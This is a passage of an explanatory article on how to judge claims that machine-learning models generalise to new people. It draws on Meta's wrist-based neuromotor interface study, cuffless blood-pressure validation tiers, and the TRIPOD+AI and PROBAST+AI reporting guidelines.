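Researchers can train a model on 10, 20, 40 and 80 people and test each version on the same new people. Memorising the people it trained on can't improve the model's score. If accuracy keeps rising, as it did in the autism study, the extra people are probably helping the model learn something that others share.

If the curve of performance on new people rises as a model trains on more people, the model is learning something that carries over, but the curve does not show what. The model may be getting better at estimating age or another trait correlated with identity. If all the extra people come from one clinic, it may be learning features of that clinic's equipment. A flat curve is ambiguous too, because the model may have learned all it can or nothing that carries over.

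Adding people to a training set usually adds records too. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare a model trained on 10 people with 40 records each against one trained on 40 people with 10 records each. Both train on 400 records, so a better result from the second would come from the variety of people.

### A wrist interface trained on thousands of people

The largest positive example is Meta's *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025), which describes a wristband that measures the electrical activity of muscles and turns hand movements into computer commands. Participants did up to three tasks: moving a cursor by bending the wrist, making nine finger and thumb gestures, and writing with an imaginary pen.

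The team first showed how much people differ. It trained a separate model for each of 100 people who had recorded at least five sessions of gestures. For 98% of them, their own model worked better than any of the other 99. Training on more sessions from one person made the model substantially better at recognising that person's gestures but helped little with other people's. The team also found no clusters of similar people, so a handful of models for different types of user would probably not have solved the problem.

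They then trained general models on many people and tested them on recordings from people left out of training:

| Task | People in the dataset | People left out for testing | Result on those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist movement | 162 | 22 | Average error below 13 degrees per second |
| Gestures | 4,900 | 100 | Over 90% correct |
| Handwriting | 6,627 | 50 | Over 90% of characters correct |

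These are state labels, so recognising the person would not have revealed the answer. The models also had no earlier examples of the test people's movements. The results are therefore strong evidence that muscle signals contain patterns that people share.

Errors fell as the number of training people rose. For handwriting, the fitted curve for the largest model is approximately:

character error (%) = 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36)

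where N is the number of training people in hundreds. This gives an error of about 28% with 100 people, 18% with 400, 12% with 1,600 and 8% with 6,400. Each fourfold increase removes about 39% of the error above 2.1%. That floor is an extrapolation, since the largest training set had 6,527 people. Each person also contributed about 75 minutes of data on average, so the curve combines the effect of more people with that of more data. The small benefit from extra sessions in the one-person models suggests that the variety of people mattered more.

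For wrist movement, the fitted exponent is −0.04, so doubling the number of people reduces the error by less than 3%. A curve from one task is a poor way to estimate how many people another task needs.

The team also tested the models live on people with no meaningful experience of using such a decoder for the task. The 20 people who tried handwriting wrote a median of 20.9 words per minute, compared with 25.1 for people writing on a surface without a pen. The 24 who tried gestures completed 0.88 per second, compared with 1.45 for people using a game controller. Everyone completed every trial, but with only 20 people in the handwriting test, up to 14% of similar users could still be unable to complete it.

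The researchers improved the handwriting model further by personalising it with data from 40 people who were not in the original training set. With a general model trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of a person's own data reduced the median error by 16%. In a separate analysis of the largest model, the median person's error fell by 8.35%, and 88% of people benefited. Personalisation generally helped most where the general model had performed worst. A model personalised to one person usually became worse for others and improved in only 7% of pairs.

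Personalisation reduced errors by less when the general model had trained on more people, but data from other people also became a poorer substitute for a person's own. When the model had trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of a person's own data helped as much as 14,000 minutes from others, and when it had trained on 200, one minute was enough to match those 14,000.

These results do not extend to all users or settings. Kaifosh and Reardon collected the data from able-bodied people in controlled environments, and say it is unclear whether the models will work for clinical populations. Supervisors coached participants during practice, and some participants also needed coaching during the live tests of gestures and handwriting. Participants took the band off and repositioned it between sessions, which makes the recordings more realistic, but they all used the same type of device.

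### Four claims and the evidence for each

"The model generalises" can mean several things. The claims below run from the narrowest to the broadest, and evidence for one does not establish the next:

| Claim: the model works for | Evidence that suffices | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| New records from known people | Tests on later days, with clearly better results than repeating each person's usual label or value | On later days, it does no better than repeating the usual label or value |
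| New people from the same study | A subject-wise test with nothing fitted on the test people, an interval over people that lies above the claimed accuracy, and similar results among people of the same age, sex and so on | The whole interval lies below the claimed accuracy, or the score falls to chance among people who share a trait |
| New people at another site or with another device | An unchanged model that reaches the claimed accuracy at several sites, or on each device named in the claim | The interval at a site or on a device covered by the claim lies below the claimed accuracy |
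| People in daily life | Days or weeks of ordinary use by new people, with missing readings counted | Errors exceed the stated limit during activities the claim covers, or the device often gives no reading |

The first claim is useful for tracking a state, such as whether someone's symptoms are severe today. It is of little use for a trait label, such as a diagnosis, because the developer already knows the label for everyone in the training set.

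A result can fail to support the second claim without refuting it. For example, if a small study reports an interval from 0.45 to 0.85, the model could be useless or good. Reporting the midpoint doesn't resolve this, so the study needs to test more people.

The third claim needs external data. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines internal validation as splitting, resampling or cross-validating the development dataset, so leave-one-subject-out testing is internal, however carefully researchers do it. It defines external validation as testing on participant data not used for development. That definition doesn't require a new hospital or sensor, so readers need to check how the external group differed from the development group.

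Potail and colleagues describe an experiment in which Weber-Boisvert and colleagues trained pulse-based blood-pressure models on intensive-care recordings and tested them on seated volunteers, then did the reverse. The models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions. Even after adjustment for heart rate, 20 of 31 features of the pulse wave differed significantly between the two datasets. The loss of predictive power refutes a claim that these models work across both settings, but they could still work for new people within one of them.

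One successful external test may also be luck. Zeng and colleagues advise researchers who have two to five datasets to test within each one and check that the results agree. With more than five, they can apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between two models, using one value per dataset. Five datasets are too few to reach the usual 0.05 significance cutoff because, even if one model wins on all of them, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six datasets it is 2/64, or 0.03.

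If researchers retrain or calibrate the model at the new site, the test supports only the claim that the model works there after adjustment. They also need to report how much local data they used for the adjustment.

Daily life adds movement, changes of posture, loose straps and long gaps since calibration. Potail and colleagues cite a commercial blood pressure bracelet that met the numerical limits of the medical standard when people sat with the wrist at heart level. The standard deviation of its errors rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and 12.5 mmHg when they stood, above the standard's limit of 8 mmHg. In another study, average errors over a day and night of normal activity were about 14 mmHg for systolic and 10 mmHg for diastolic pressure.

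Missing readings can make such results look better than they are. Suppose a watch rejects 40% of its recordings because the wearer was moving, and is accurate on the rest. Its average error then mostly describes people at rest. Researchers should report the share of rejected readings for each activity and each person, since a few people may get almost no readings.

### How the claims compare with the blood-pressure ladder

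Potail and colleagues rank evidence for blood pressure measurement in four tiers. The lowest is physiological plausibility, where a signal is related to blood pressure. The second is algorithmic feasibility, where a model reproduces the pressures in a particular dataset. The third, validated measurement performance, requires tests on new people, separation in time and a clear account of any calibration. The highest is clinical utility, where the measurement safely changes a decision about diagnosis or treatment.

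Their third tier combines claims about new people from the same source with claims about other sites, and the two are better kept apart. They place a study there that tested 510 intensive-care patients by leaving one out at a time, though they note that its data came from a single institution. That study supports only the first kind of claim. Its placement also conflicts with their own rule that a low error on a retrospective database reaches the second tier at most.

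They also describe five practical stages, which are more useful for planning a study:

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Retrospective benchmark | Can the model estimate blood pressure from existing data? |
| Controlled validation | Does the device work under standard conditions? |
| Ambulatory validation | Does it work outside the laboratory? |
| Longitudinal validation | Does it stay accurate over time? |
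| Clinical outcome study | Does it improve care? |

A retrospective benchmark can support the first two claims in the earlier table, but the claim about daily life needs the ambulatory and longitudinal stages. There is no separate stage for testing at another site, although elsewhere in their review Potail and colleagues call external validation the stronger test.

The last stage, clinical utility, goes beyond all four claims. A device can measure blood pressure accurately in daily life without improving anyone's health, for example if doctors don't know how to act on hundreds of readings a day. None of the six studies that Potail and colleagues placed on their ladder reached this stage. Their review also cites a 2022 search that found 205 commercial cuffless devices, only 11 of which had any validity testing.

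The evidence needed also depends on what a product is for. According to the review, a wellness device that shows trends must get the direction of change right. A system for adjusting medication must be accurate in absolute mmHg throughout the high range, stay accurate between calibrations, and have evidence that it improves outcomes.

### What current reporting guidance asks for

Two guidelines cover medical prediction models of all kinds. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report. PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging how far to trust a study, has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

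Both papers define test data in a way that rules out record-wise testing for claims about new people. Collins and colleagues state that no participants should overlap between the test data and the data used for training or tuning, and that the test data should represent the population in which the model will be used. Moons and colleagues give nearly the same rule on overlap but qualify it with "ideally".

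PROBAST+AI separates risk of bias from applicability. A subject-wise test with a leak in feature selection has a high risk of bias, because its score is systematically wrong even for the people studied. A flawless test on healthy students may have a low risk of bias but poor applicability to elderly patients. Moons and colleagues also define imprecision as a wide confidence interval caused by a small test sample. A study can have a low risk of bias and good applicability and still be too imprecise to support its claim.

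Collins and colleagues also write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". A test measures how a model performed for certain people in a certain setting, and its performance can change with the population or the equipment. A paper should therefore name the people, device and conditions for which it has evidence, instead of calling the model validated.

Studies with many records per person need to report further details. Potail and colleagues ask for the number of subjects, not just windows, in each part of the data, along with the sensor's position, the calibration procedure, the share of failed readings and the intended use. For comparisons between models, Zeng and colleagues ask for the number of folds and repeats, the exact test, and how many values went into it. Readers can often tell from that last number that the researchers wrongly treated records as independent,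 for example when a study of 40 people used 1,600 values in its t-test.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist. A high score makes a study easier to judge but doesn't strengthen its evidence. If researchers report every item correctly for a record-wise test on ten people, readers will know that the test provides almost no evidence about how the model would perform on anyone else.
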